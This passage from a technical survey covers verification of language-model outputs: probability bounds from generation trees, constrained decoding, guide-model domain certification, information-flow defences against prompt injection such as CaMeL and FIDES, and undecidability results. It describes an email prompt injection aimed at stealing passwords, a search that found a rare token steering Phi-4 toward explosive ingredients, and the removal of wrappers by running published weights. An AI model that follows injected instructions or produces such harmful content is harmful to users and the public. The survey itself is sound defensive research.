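P(φ in the kept texts)  ≤  P(φ)  ≤  P(φ in the kept texts) + discarded probability
```

These are the same bounds as in BEAVER, but the tool uses different rules to choose which texts to extend. It discards tokens with a probability below 0.5% and texts with a probability below 0.0001, and it cuts off texts after 20 tokens. The model checker PRISM then evaluates the chain.

In the manufacturing model, a valid plan begins with a step that gives the part its shape, continues with any refining steps and ends with any finishing steps. For the version trained on 70% of the possible parts, finished plans have an average probability of at least 0.974. None of the kept plans has its steps in the wrong order, so by the theorem the model produces a wrongly ordered plan with average probability at most 0.026, the discarded mass. For the version trained on 10% of the parts, the bound is 0.155.

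Guarantees for single prompts can be combined to describe how a model behaves across many inputs. For 25% of test parts, the version trained on 10% of the data provably has at least a 0.9 probability of producing a correctly ordered plan. This share rises to 97% with 30% of the data and to 100% with 50%. The true shares can't be lower, because the tool counts only probabilities it has proved.

Extending more of the tree helps only slightly. On a sample of parts for the 70% version, lowering the token threshold by a factor of 50 raised the proved probability of a finished plan only from 0.975 to 0.981. The remaining 1.9% is spread over many continuations that are each too unlikely to keep. A refinement loop that repeatedly extends the five most probable discarded branches has the same limitation. For the version trained on 1% of the data, five rounds reduced the median discarded mass only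 from 0.929 to 0.919.

An engineer can also use the chain to find an example of a violation. If each step has length −log p, the shortest path to a violation is the most likely one, so a standard shortest-path algorithm finds it. For one part, the most likely wrongly ordered plan from the 1% version begins with grinding, a finishing step, and has a probability of 0.0035. Greedy decoding never produces this plan.

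The same tool analysed a GPT-2 model with 87 million parameters that writes molecules in a text notation called SMILES. The model's vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens is 50 times as large as the manufacturing model's. A chemistry program checked whether each finished text describes a possible molecule. Building a chain took about eight minutes per prompt on average, compared with less than a second for the manufacturing model.

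For 90 of the 200 prompts, the chain contained at least one valid molecule. On average over these prompts, finished texts had a total probability of 0.248 and valid molecules 0.084, so about two thirds of the finished probability belongs to invalid molecules. The other 0.752 belongs to unfinished texts, so the theorem only guarantees that the average probability of a valid molecule is between 0.084 and 0.836. Spieker and colleagues also write that the model never produces a valid molecule for the remaining 110 prompts, but they showed this only for the texts their chain kept.

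### Searching only for harm

A user who wants to prove that a model can cause harm needs only a lower bound on how often it does. Nazeri and colleagues compute one by searching the tree for harmful texts and adding up their probabilities. The search can skip any part of the tree, because missing a text only lowers the sum.

To guide the search, they collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt and average the network's internal vectors over each group. The difference between the two averages points in a direction associated with harm. Each unfinished text then gets the score

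```
(similarity to this direction, summed over layers + b / length) × probability
```

where the constant b gives short texts a better chance. Half of the budget goes to extending the highest-scoring texts by their K likeliest tokens. The other half completes promising texts by always adding the likeliest token, until the text becomes harmful or reaches 128 tokens. If the direction is poorly chosen, the search wastes runs, but the bound stays correct.

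In the second half of the published pseudocode, a text that turns out to be harmful remains among the candidates, so the program can select it again and count its probability twice. The bound is sound only if the program removes such texts. The pseudocode also appears to use probabilities after the cut to K tokens. If the cut rescales them, the bound applies to sampling from those K tokens and may be too high for sampling from the full vocabulary.

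The search can find harmful responses that ordinary sampling would almost certainly miss. When Microsoft's Phi-4 was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, an odd token, "IAA", repeatedly appeared among the ten most likely tokens despite its low probability. After this token, the model named forbidden ingredients. Developers could use such examples in further training.

Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the search by Nazeri and colleagues and ran it on 50 prompts per task with the same budget as BEAVER. For toxicity with Gemma-3-12B, the search certified 20 prompts as risky, compared with 47 for BEAVER. But a prompt counted as risky in this test only if violations had a probability above 10%, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer harm.

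### Confidence intervals from samples

All these methods need the model's next-token probabilities, which companies often don't disclose. A user who can only read responses can still bound the probability of a violation statistically. Suppose x of n independent responses contain a violation. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from p₁ to p₂, where

```
P(x or more violations in n responses, if each has probability p₁) = α/2
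P(x or fewer violations in n responses, if each has probability p₂) = α/2
```

With α = 0.05, the interval contains the true probability in at least 95% of repeated experiments. If none of the n responses is a violation, p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). In that case, 36 responses bring p₂ below 0.1, but bringing it below one in a million takes about 3.7 million.

Nazeri and colleagues compared these intervals with their lower bound, allowing each method 1,000 generated tokens. At temperature 1 with the ten likeliest tokens, the results were:

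| Model and request | 95% interval from samples | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosive for peaceful use | 0 to 0.264 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive for a bomb | 0 to 0.052 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hacking Wi-Fi | 0 to 0.092 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 0 to 0.102 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

No sample was harmful, so every interval starts at 0. The tree search gives a positive lower bound in each case, but the bound for Phi-4 adds little to the earlier finding that every text is possible. The bound for the bomb request is one in 2.4 million, which could matter to a service with many users. Combining the two methods still leaves a range of 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.052 for this request, a factor of more than 100,000.

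For common violations, confidence intervals work much better. If seven of ten responses are toxic, the 99% interval for the probability of a toxic response starts at about 0.26, above the 0.1 threshold for a risky prompt. Ten responses of 32 tokens take 320 network runs, whereas BEAVER used about 595 per toxicity prompt for Gemma-3-12B. The sampling verifier in the BEAVER comparison performs poorly on toxicity because it adds up the probabilities of distinct texts and doesn't use the number of toxic samples. Statistical sampling could classify many of the same prompts with a similar number of network runs, if the user accepts a small chance of error.

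Wadhwa and colleagues combine the two kinds of guarantee to cover many prompts. For each task, they drew 300 prompts at random from a set of 4,096 to 10,000 combinations of requests and adversarial instructions. BEAVER bounds each prompt without statistical error, and a Clopper–Pearson interval then bounds the share of all combinations that BEAVER would classify as risky. For toxicity with Llama-3.3-70B, this share is at least 89.5% with 95% confidence. On the email task, it is at least 42% for every model. The interval's upper end isn't an upper bound on the true share of risky prompts, because some prompts that BEAVER leaves undecided may also be risky.

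### The length barrier

The number of network runs that sampling needs grows in proportion to the length of the responses, but the difficulty of exploring the tree grows much faster. Suppose the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9. After 66 tokens, even the most likely text has a probability of only 0.9⁶⁶ ≈ 0.00096. If every response is at least this long, an analysis with a tolerance of 0.001 stops before it has classified any finished text, so its bounds are still 0 and 1 unless it has found a violation in an unfinished text.

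Lowering the tolerance soon takes too much computation. If the remaining probability of 0.1 always goes to one other token, covering half of the total probability requires about 100 million texts at 66 tokens each, and more than 10¹⁷ at 132 tokens each.

The same trend appears in BEAVER's results for much shorter texts. Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance for Qwen3-4B and measured the average number of runs and the width of the final interval:

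| Tolerance | Code: runs | Code: U − L | Toxicity: runs | Toxicity: U − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 82 | 0.268 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 561 | 0.224 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 4,068 | 0.178 |

Each tenfold reduction took five to seven times as many runs. For toxicity, it narrowed the interval by only 16–21%.

When outputs are long, proving that a prompt is safe is harder than proving that it is risky. At a threshold of 0.9, a prompt is risky once the analysis has rejected more than 10% of the probability, and one early violation can rule out a huge number of continuations at once. To prove the prompt safe, the analysis has to accept finished texts that cover at least 90% of the probability. It could also accept unfinished texts if no later token can undo compliance, as with "contains a warning". Safety is therefore especially hard to prove when a harmless response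 can be worded in many ways. In a test with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, 301 of the sampled reasoning texts ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER could certify the answer as safe for only one of these 301, because a refusal can continue in so many ways.

Reasoning texts are too long to explore as a tree, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 for each of ten prompts per task and applied BEAVER only to the answer that follows each one. The bounds are sound for each sampled reasoning text, but conclusions about the model's reasoning in general are statistical. For insecure code, the same model wrote 164 reasoning texts whose draft code passed the checker, and BEAVER certified the answer as risky after 80 of them. In the cases Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft had passed only because it stopped before the insecure line, which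 the model then wrote in its answer.

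## Bounds that hold by construction

Exploring the generation tree covers one prompt at a time and takes more network runs as texts get longer. A developer who controls the generation loop can avoid both limits by changing the loop so that every output has the property, whatever the network computes. The filter on the toy model did this by printing a text only if it contained no b, but it withheld 37.5% of the texts. Constrained decoding applies the filter at every token, so it can steer the model away from a violation before the text is finished.

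### One step of a mask

A constrained decoder starts from a set of allowed texts. At each step it masks, or removes, the tokens after which no allowed text is reachable:

```
token t may follow s    ⇔   some continuation c makes s + t + c an allowed text
END may follow s        ⇔   s is itself an allowed text
```

The first line removes exactly the tokens that create a lasting violation. Suppose the allowed texts are JSON objects with a single whole number:

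```
object  →  {"age": number }
number  →  one or more digits
```

After the unfinished text `{"age":4`, a step might look like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Can an allowed text follow? | Probability after the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `}` | 0.3 | yes, the object is complete | 0.50 |
| `2` | 0.2 | yes, for example `{"age":42}` | 0.33 |
| `2}` | 0.1 | yes, the object is complete | 0.17 |
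| ` years` | 0.3 | no | 0 |
| END | 0.1 | no, the brace is missing | 0 |

Every finished output is an allowed text, by induction. The empty text can be extended to an allowed text, each added token preserves this property, and generation can end only when the text is allowed. The proof doesn't depend on the prompt, the weights, or how the next token is chosen from those that remain. Without the mask, a model under full sampling can produce any text, but the mask sets some probabilities to exactly zero. The guarantee covers only finished texts. If the model keeps adding digits until it reaches the length limit, the output is a fragment with no closing brace.

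The token `2}` spans two grammar symbols, a number and a closing brace. A decoder that matches each whole token against a single symbol would reject it even when it is a valid continuation. Running the grammar over the characters inside each token avoids this.

The end of the text so far can also be ambiguous. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of writing a sum of odd integers whose total is even. After `1+2`, the 2 may be a complete number or the first digit of a longer one. The token `+` is ruled out because it would end the number at 2, which is even. Another `2` is allowed because the text can still become `1+221`.

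### How a mask changes the odds

A masked model does not behave like the original model restricted to allowed texts. Suppose the toy model may write only ab or ba:

| Text | Original probability | Share among allowed texts | Probability with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.024 | 19% | 67% |
| ba | 0.105 | 81% | 33% |

Without the mask, the model generates ba more than four times as often as ab. With the mask, it generates ab twice as often as ba. At the first step, the mask removes only the end token, which leaves a twice as likely as b, and every later token is forced. The mask checks whether b can follow a, but it does not account for the low probability the model assigns to that step.

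Sampling whole texts and discarding the forbidden ones would give the shares in the third column, but it would take about eight attempts for each accepted text. A mask changes the probabilities, so the probability bound that BEAVER computes for the unmasked model doesn't apply to the masked one.

### Approximating the possible completions

For many grammars, a program can decide exactly whether an unfinished text has an allowed completion. For conditions on what a program means, this is generally undecidable, and the decoder needs an approximation. Program analysis enters here, applied to the unfinished text instead of the network. The approximation can err in two directions:

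| The test | Finished outputs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| accepts some texts that have no allowed completion | allowed, if a final check confirms it | dead ends |
| rejects some texts that have an allowed completion | allowed | the model can't write some valid texts |

The first row describes an over-approximation of the possible completions. Papers on constrained decoding call such a test complete because it never rejects valid text. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that an exact test has no dead ends. The vocabulary contains all common single characters, so without a length limit, some token always leads towards an allowed text.

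*Prompting Is Programming* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2023) describes LMQL, an early system of the first kind. LMQL is a query language that lets users attach conditions to a prompt, such as a word limit. The interpreter evaluates each condition on the unfinished text and works out whether the result can still change. Once the text exceeds a word limit, adding more can't fix it, so the decoder masks the tokens that would exceed the limit. Tokens that the interpreter can't rule out stay available.

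Types are a harder case. A type system is a set of rules about which kinds of values an operation accepts, and Mündler and colleagues found that violations of these rules caused 94% of compilation errors in TypeScript code from language models. An ordinary type checker, like an ordinary JSON checker, rejects unfinished text that can still be completed. Their decoder instead checks whether a valid completion exists by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. In their example, the unfinished program ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires a string. The decoder allows `.toString()` because it converts the number to a string. It rejects `, 10)`, which CodeLlama 34B wrote when unconstrained, because that would fix the argument as a number.

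The search handles a core part of TypeScript and rejects valid programs that use anything else, so it belongs in the second row of the table, while ChopChop's type test belongs in the first. ChopChop treats an unfinished program as the set of syntax trees its completions could have. This set is usually infinite, but a finite structure with loops can describe it, much as a grammar does. The user supplies functions that remove trees from the set, and the decoder rejects a token if no trees remain.

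No such structure can hold exactly the well-typed programs, so Nagy and colleagues use a larger set. In a call f(x), for example, the permitted type of x depends on f. An unfinished f may stand for infinitely many functions, so the test leaves x unrestricted until f is complete. This loses little precision in practice, because the model writes from left to right and finishes f before starting x.

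They tried three models on 72 TypeScript tasks at five temperatures each, and counted how many of the 360 programs compiled:

| Model | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop's type test | Mündler and colleagues' tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 214 | 126 | 274 | 337 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 308 | 289 | 339 | 351 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 259 | 236 | 319 | 347 |

The grammar alone did worse than no constraint, probably because it covers only a small part of TypeScript and so rejects many programs that would compile. The older tool supports more of the language. The three models were also given ten tasks that ask for an equivalent version of a short program, again at five temperatures. Without constraints, they succeeded in 0, 13 and 13 of 50 runs each, and with a test for equivalence, in 45, 41 and 38.

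For CodeLlama-13B, the type test added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token to the 81 the model takes on its own, more than doubling the running time. Nagy and colleagues, however, consider the computational overhead very small.

Dead ends do occur. In one program that CodeLlama-7B wrote with only the grammar enforced, the model declared a variable as constant and later tried to decrease it in a loop. A type test would block the decrease, but by then the program's plan depends on it. Nagy and colleagues report that models rarely recover from such conflicts. At best they fill the remaining space with harmless code such as comments, and at worst with nested arithmetic that slows the test until time runs out.

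### Errors that depend on values

Types don't show whether a divisor is zero. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, apply constrained decoding to errors of this sort in C programs. Take the fragment

```
int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
*x = 16 / num;
```

The function `malloc` returns a null pointer if it can't allocate memory, and `num` may be zero. The second line therefore contains two possible errors, both lasting. The decoder represents the unwritten parts of the program as holes, each standing for anything the grammar permits there. It translates the program and its holes into logical formulas, and an automatic solver looks for a way to fill the holes without an error. If the solver proves that no such way exists, the decoder rejects the token.

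Solvers sometimes reach their time limit without an answer. The decoder can then reject the token, which is safe but may block a valid program, or accept it, relying on a later check to catch any error. Maghera and colleagues tested the second policy with CodeLlama-13B on 77 tasks, with a limit of five seconds per check. Between 22% and 25% of checks ran out of time. The median rejection took one or two milliseconds, and the median acceptance took one to two seconds. At the lowest temperature, 912 timeouts took a total of 76 minutes, or about one minute per task.

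Checks were slowest in the middle of an expression. After `arr[i`, the index could still be `i`, `i + 1` or any other expression that begins with `i`, and the solver has to consider them all. Once the statement is complete, the solver has only one case to check. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking at the end of each statement is more practical than checking every token.

In one of the generated programs, the line `assert(arr)` stops execution if the pointer `arr` is null. Without this line, the decoder rejected the bracket in a later `arr[`, as it should. The prototype can't replace earlier tokens, so if the model writes `*` to read from a pointer and no pointer is known to be safe, generation cannot continue. The paper doesn't report how many of the 77 programs reached a verified end or how the model did without constraints, so the experiment measures the method's overhead but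 not its benefit. The rules also lack a full model of memory, so a program can pass every check and still read outside an array.

### Programs that compile and programs that work

Mündler and colleagues tested type constraints on six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. They reported that the constraints reduced the number of programs with compilation errors by 75% on one set of programming tasks and by 56% on another. The constraints also raised the share of programs that passed their tests by 3.5% in relative terms. The median running time increased by 39% and 52% on the two sets.

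These figures depend on how the researchers ran the comparison. They kept every program that compiled without constraints and applied the constraints only when generating the others again. This imitates a tool that supports all of TypeScript. It also means that the constraints could not spoil a program that was already correct.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the test with the constraints active for every program. They used the same six models and generated about 104,000 programs in total. These are results for three of the models on the first set of tasks at a temperature of 0.1:

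| Model | Passes tests, unconstrained | Passes tests, constrained | Compiles, unconstrained | Compiles, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

Unconstrained decoding passed more tests in every setting, although in two of them the difference was not statistically significant. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the loss to valid programs that the tool rejects. For example, TypeScript allows a call to a helper function that is defined further down, but the tool does not. When a model would otherwise write such a call, the mask forces a continuation to which the model assigns low probability. This is the same distortion as in the toy example, made worse because the tool is too strict. The text then degenerates, and the run hits its limit of 1,000 tokens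 or 300 seconds. At the temperature in the table, this happened in 3.5% to 6.4% of constrained runs for these three models and almost never without constraints.

In the same table, 9.1% of the constrained programs from Qwen-2.5-32B failed to compile, but only 3.5% ran out of time or tokens. That is hard to reconcile with Biagiola and colleagues' overall figure of 0.69% for invalid programs apart from timeouts. Even 0.69% is above the zero that the theorem guarantees. The theorem covers a simplified language, and nobody has verified the tool's more than 11,000 lines of Python.

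Constraints helped when the test was complete, meaning that it accepted every valid program. With a complete syntax test, the share of correct programs rose by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Incomplete versions of the test reduced that share by up to 97%. Fine-tuning a model on programs that the type constraints permit also narrowed the gap and reduced the number of runs that timed out by 53–73%.

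Even a perfect test guarantees only the condition it checks. When Nagy and colleagues enforced only the grammar of a small functional language, CodeLlama-7B output an English sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program". That language reads consecutive words as function calls, so the sentence is a syntactically valid program. The equivalence test rejects it because the words are undefined variables. Stronger conditions exclude more nonsense, but no grammar can detect that `{"age":42}` is wrong for a person aged 24.

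### A smaller model as a yardstick

"Stay on medical topics" has no grammar. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, replace the grammar with a second language model, the guide, which they train only on texts from the permitted domain. The guide never sees the user's prompt. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the main model answers prompt x with text y, g(y) for the guide's probability of y, and N for the number of tokens in y. The system samples an answer and returns it only if

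```
log₂( p(y | x) / g(y) )  ≤  k · N
```

The constant k sets how far the main model may exceed the guide per token. If the answer fails, the system tries again, up to T times, then declines to answer.

The bound follows in two lines. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the whole system returns y, and take T = 1:

```
y fails the test:     q(y | x) = 0
y passes the test:    q(y | x) = p(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · g(y)
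```

In both cases q(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · g(y). Each further attempt can add at most the same amount, so the limit for T attempts is T · 2^(kN) · g(y). The prompt doesn't appear in this limit, so the limit holds for every prompt, including any an attacker may invent.

Suppose k = 2, so that the main model's probability may exceed the guide's by a factor of at most 4 per token. Consider two ten-token answers, one medical and one giving advice on tax fraud. The main model gives each token of both answers a probability of 0.1. The guide gives 0.05 per token to the medical answer and 0.01 to the tax fraud answer. The ratios are 2 and 10, so the medical answer passes and the tax fraud answer fails. No prompt can make the system return the tax fraud answer with a probability above (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. A prompt that makes the main model more likely to write that answer also raises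 the ratio, so the answer still fails. It can pass only if the prompt makes the main model unlikely to write it.

Emde and colleagues tried this on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. The main models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the guides had 34 to 184 million. The researchers set k so that the test rejected 10% of the texts that belong to the domain. The bound was then below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic texts.

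Stricter bounds require more refusals. For the medical system, they measured performance on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, and counted a question only if the main model chose the right option and the reference answer passed the test:

| Bound on each off-topic text in the test set | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Each bound concerns one exact text, and this is a serious weakness. Almost any particular answer of fifty tokens is improbable, including the ones a user wants. What a hospital needs to know is how likely the system is to return any off-topic text at all. Adding up the bounds for all off-topic texts of N tokens gives

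```
P(off-topic answer of N tokens)  ≤  T · 2^(kN) · (guide's probability of such an answer)
```

With k = 2, the factor 2^(kN) is about a million for ten tokens and 10⁶⁰ for a hundred. In the medical test, the k that best separated the two kinds of text was 5.35, which gives a factor of about 10¹⁶ for ten tokens. The total bound is then vacuous unless the guide gives all off-topic texts of that length a combined probability below 10⁻¹⁶. Emde and colleagues regard the sum over all off-topic texts as intractable and report the largest bound over a finite list of them.

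They suggest that a service that receives ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic answer from such a list per year should aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so this bound is low enough if the list contains a single text. If the list contains 1,000 texts, the same bound on each text allows over 300 of these answers a year.

The guide assigns probabilities without using the prompt, which makes the proof possible but also limits what the system can detect. For example, it gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about tax returns, where that is a good answer, or showers, where it is a bad one. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The method can therefore keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but not from recommending the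 wrong dose.

### Letting the model write anything

The set of all strings was a useless bound on the model's output. It becomes useful when the goal is a fact about the program that calls the model. Consider an assistant that runs these three lines:

```
address = contacts["Bob"]
summary = model("Summarise: " + newest_email)
send(address, summary)
```

An analysis can prove that the message goes to Bob even if it assumes that `summary` could be any string. This matters because the email may contain a prompt injection, which is text with instructions from an outsider to the model, such as to forward the user's passwords to a stranger. The model may follow them, but its output cannot change the first argument of `send`, which is the recipient.

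Larger programs need a systematic way to track influence, which information-flow analysis provides by giving each value a label, such as "trusted" or "untrusted". Any result computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted. The two labels form an abstract domain, and the rule for combining them is a join. The analysis treats a model call as an operation whose output carries the least trusted label among its inputs, so it doesn't need to analyze the network's internals. A policy then specifies which labels each tool accepts.

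*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, an agent system built around this idea. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program like the one above. A second model, with no access to tools, extracts information from emails and web pages. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin of each value and checks the policy before every tool call. Text in an email therefore can't add a step to the program, and a value taken from the email can't reach a tool if the policy forbids it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt injections, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

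FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses an ordinary agent that plans as it goes. Normally, once such an agent reads an untrusted email, all its later decisions are untrusted too. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables that the planning model can pass to tools without seeing their contents. It also tracks which data are confidential, so a policy can stop private information from reaching an outsider. Garby and colleagues later proved a noninterference theorem that extends this kind of guarantee to every program in a small language for agents.

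Utility falls most on tasks that require the agent to follow instructions it finds along the way. For example, the request "Do what my landlord asks in her email" makes untrusted text part of the plan. The system must then refuse, ask the user to approve each step, or accept the risk. Frequent approval requests weaken the guarantee if users stop reading them. The policy also doesn't prevent every harm. In the three-line program, the outsider can't redirect the message, but can still make the summary false or put a link to a fraudulent website in it.

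### When users can remove the wrapper

All three methods give guarantees about a system, but not about the network inside it. Emde and colleagues built their medical chatbot on Llama-3-8B. Anyone can download that model's weights and run them without the guide, which removes the restriction on topics. A user who controls the generation loop can also remove a mask, since it is only a few lines of code in that loop.

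Whether a wrapper still protects anyone after the model's weights are published depends on where the harm comes from. If the text itself is dangerous, as with instructions for a weapon, the wrapper no longer protects anyone, and only a guarantee about the bare model would help. A company that keeps its model private can rely on the wrapper as long as the weights don't leak. For agents, the danger usually comes from access. If every route to a bank's accounts passes through a guard program, a person with their own copy of the model still can't move anyone's money.

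## How hard the problem is in principle

When harmful text can come straight from published weights, only a guarantee about the model alone helps. Three different limits could prevent such a guarantee. There may be no algorithm that answers a question for every model, an algorithm may exist but take too long, or a particular analysis may be too coarse to prove something true. The common objection that theory rules such guarantees out tends to confuse these limits. They rest on different assumptions, only some of which hold for deployed models.

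### The argument from Rice's theorem

A popular argument supposedly shows that nobody can verify a language model, because the model is a program and, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any interesting property of programs.

The idea behind the theorem fits in two lines. Take any program P that prints nothing, and build a new program from it:

```
run P
print "b"
```

Any program P can be turned into a new program that prints a chosen output b exactly when P finishes. An algorithm that could decide for every program whether it ever prints b could therefore also decide whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every P. Henry Rice later extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none has.

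The theorem that program behavior is undecidable in general applies to programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory. One pass through a transformer is a fixed number of arithmetic operations, and the generation loop stops at its length limit. Under greedy decoding, an algorithm can therefore decide whether a model ever writes a given output by running it on every prompt that fits into its context, though this would take far too long in practice. Programs on a laptop also fall outside the theorem, strictly speaking, because the laptop's memory is finite, but they are still hard to verify.

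Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always answers and is always right, but it allows a sound analysis that sometimes returns "don't know". Program analysers have worked this way since the 1970s.

The theorem does apply when the property concerns code that the model writes, such as "the program in the answer always finishes". Bounding the probability of this property requires a checker, and no checker can classify every program correctly. A limit of 1,000 tokens leaves finitely many programs, so a correct table of answers exists, but no general method can compute such a table for every length limit. A developer can avoid the problem by changing the property to "finishes within ten seconds", or by using a checker that rejects some programs that do finish.

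The problem is also undecidable for agents that, unlike a bare model, can read and write files without limit and run until they stop on their own. The model then acts as the control unit of a general computer, with the files as its memory. With suitable weights, such an agent can run any program, so no algorithm can decide for all such agents whether they ever make a forbidden tool call. A guard in front of the tool still works, because it checks each call when it happens and doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

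### Is there a text that the model accepts?

Most results about transformers themselves concern whether a given transformer, which reads a text and accepts or rejects it, accepts any text at all. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, call this the satisfiability problem. Many verification questions contain it. To prove that a model accepts only texts in which a value follows every key, an analyst asks whether it accepts any text that breaks this rule. Asking whether some prompt can make "bleach" the most likely next token has the same form, if accepting means that "bleach" gets the highest logit.

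No algorithm solves this problem for all transformers of a certain type. The proof uses a puzzle in which tiles fill a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The rules specify which tiles may lie side by side, which may lie one above the other, and which tiles must come first and last. No algorithm can decide, for every such puzzle, whether it can be solved with some number of rows.

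For any tiling puzzle, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange construct a four-layer transformer that accepts exactly the correct solutions, written out row by row. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position in the text. In the third layer, attention heads look up the previous tile, the next tile and the tile in the same column of the next row, and the feed-forward part checks each pair against the rules. The last layer combines the results. An algorithm that could decide whether a transformer accepts any input at all would therefore also decide whether each puzzle has a solution.

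The construction relies on texts of unlimited length and on position numbers that grow with them. The result holds even if the numbers inside the network are inexact, as long as their bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length. The construction also uses an unusual form of attention called hardmax, which gives all weight to the highest-scoring position and splits it equally in a tie. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes hard attention as a replacement for softmax that researchers use for theoretical purposes.

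In 2024, it was not known whether the undecidability result holds for softmax attention. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does, even with two layers and no information about token order. The proof uses another undecidable problem, whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Each variable is represented by the number of times a particular token occurs, and attention can multiply such counts. Suppose 4 of 10 tokens are a and 5 are b. A head that attends equally to all positions computes the share of a, 0.4. The feed-forward part keeps this value at the positions of b and sets it to zero elsewhere, so the average in the next layer is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the product of the two shares. The survey *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) also reports undecidability for hard attention without position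 information.

Softmax therefore doesn't make the problem decidable for deployed models, but fixed precision does. Distinguishing texts by their counts takes more precision as the texts get longer, and bfloat16 already stores 1/1000 and 1/1001 as the same value. Other results for softmax have similar requirements. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, since ordinary softmax can't keep attention concentrated on single positions in arbitrarily long texts.

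*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) shows that softmax can imitate hardmax if the top score is far enough ahead of the others. For inputs of limited length, large enough weights can make the lead sufficient. If one score leads 1,000 others by 1, the others still get 99.7% of the attention, but multiplying all scores by 14 reduces their share to less than 0.1%. Constructions that use hard attention can therefore work in softmax models with suitable weights, although training may never produce those weights.

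### Recurrent models and the end token

Probabilities raise the same difficulty. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies recurrent language models with a single ReLU layer, a softmax output and exact fractions as weights. Such a network can store a whole text in the digits of one number by multiplying the number by ten at each step and adding the next digit. This gives it unlimited memory, which, by an older theorem, lets it simulate any computer program.

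Chen and colleagues make the probability of the end token depend on the simulated program. While the program runs, this probability shrinks so fast that, if the program never finishes, all finite texts together receive less than 15% of the probability. If the program finishes, the end token becomes more and more likely, and the model stops with probability 1. Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every such network whether it stops with probability 1. The same construction shows that no algorithm can decide whether some text has a probability above 0.12. If the program runs forever, no text has a probability that high, and if it finishes, some text has a probability of at least 0.25.

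Whether a network's likeliest text has a probability above c becomes decidable if the network is known to stop with probability 1. An algorithm can list all texts and add up their probabilities until it finds a text with probability above c or the total exceeds 1 − c. In the second case, less than c remains, so no other text can have a probability above c. But no computable function of the network's size limits how long the likeliest text can be. If the problem is restricted to texts up to a length polynomial in the network's size, it is NP-complete.

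These results need both exact fractions and texts of any length. A recurrent network with 100 state values of 16 bits each has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁸¹) states. All of these questions are therefore decidable for it, but no computer could list that many states.

### What finite length and precision change

The complexity classes in the next table describe how the work grows with the size of the question. In an NP problem, an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, while NEXPTIME allows exponential time for this check. "Complete" means as hard as any problem in the class. Most researchers believe that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and for NEXPTIME-complete problems this is proven. The table gives the results of Sälzer and colleagues from 2024:

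| Length of the text | Numbers in the network | Is there an accepted text? |
|---|---|---|
| unlimited | bits grow with the logarithm of the length | undecidable |
| unlimited | fixed number of bits, repeating position vectors | decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| at most n, with n written in binary | any computable arithmetic | NEXPTIME-complete |
| at most n, with n written as n strokes | any computable arithmetic | NP-complete |

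The last two rows describe the same problem with a different measure of size. A limit of 128,000 tokens takes 17 binary digits to write down, so work that grows exponentially with the number of digits may grow only in proportion to the number of tokens.

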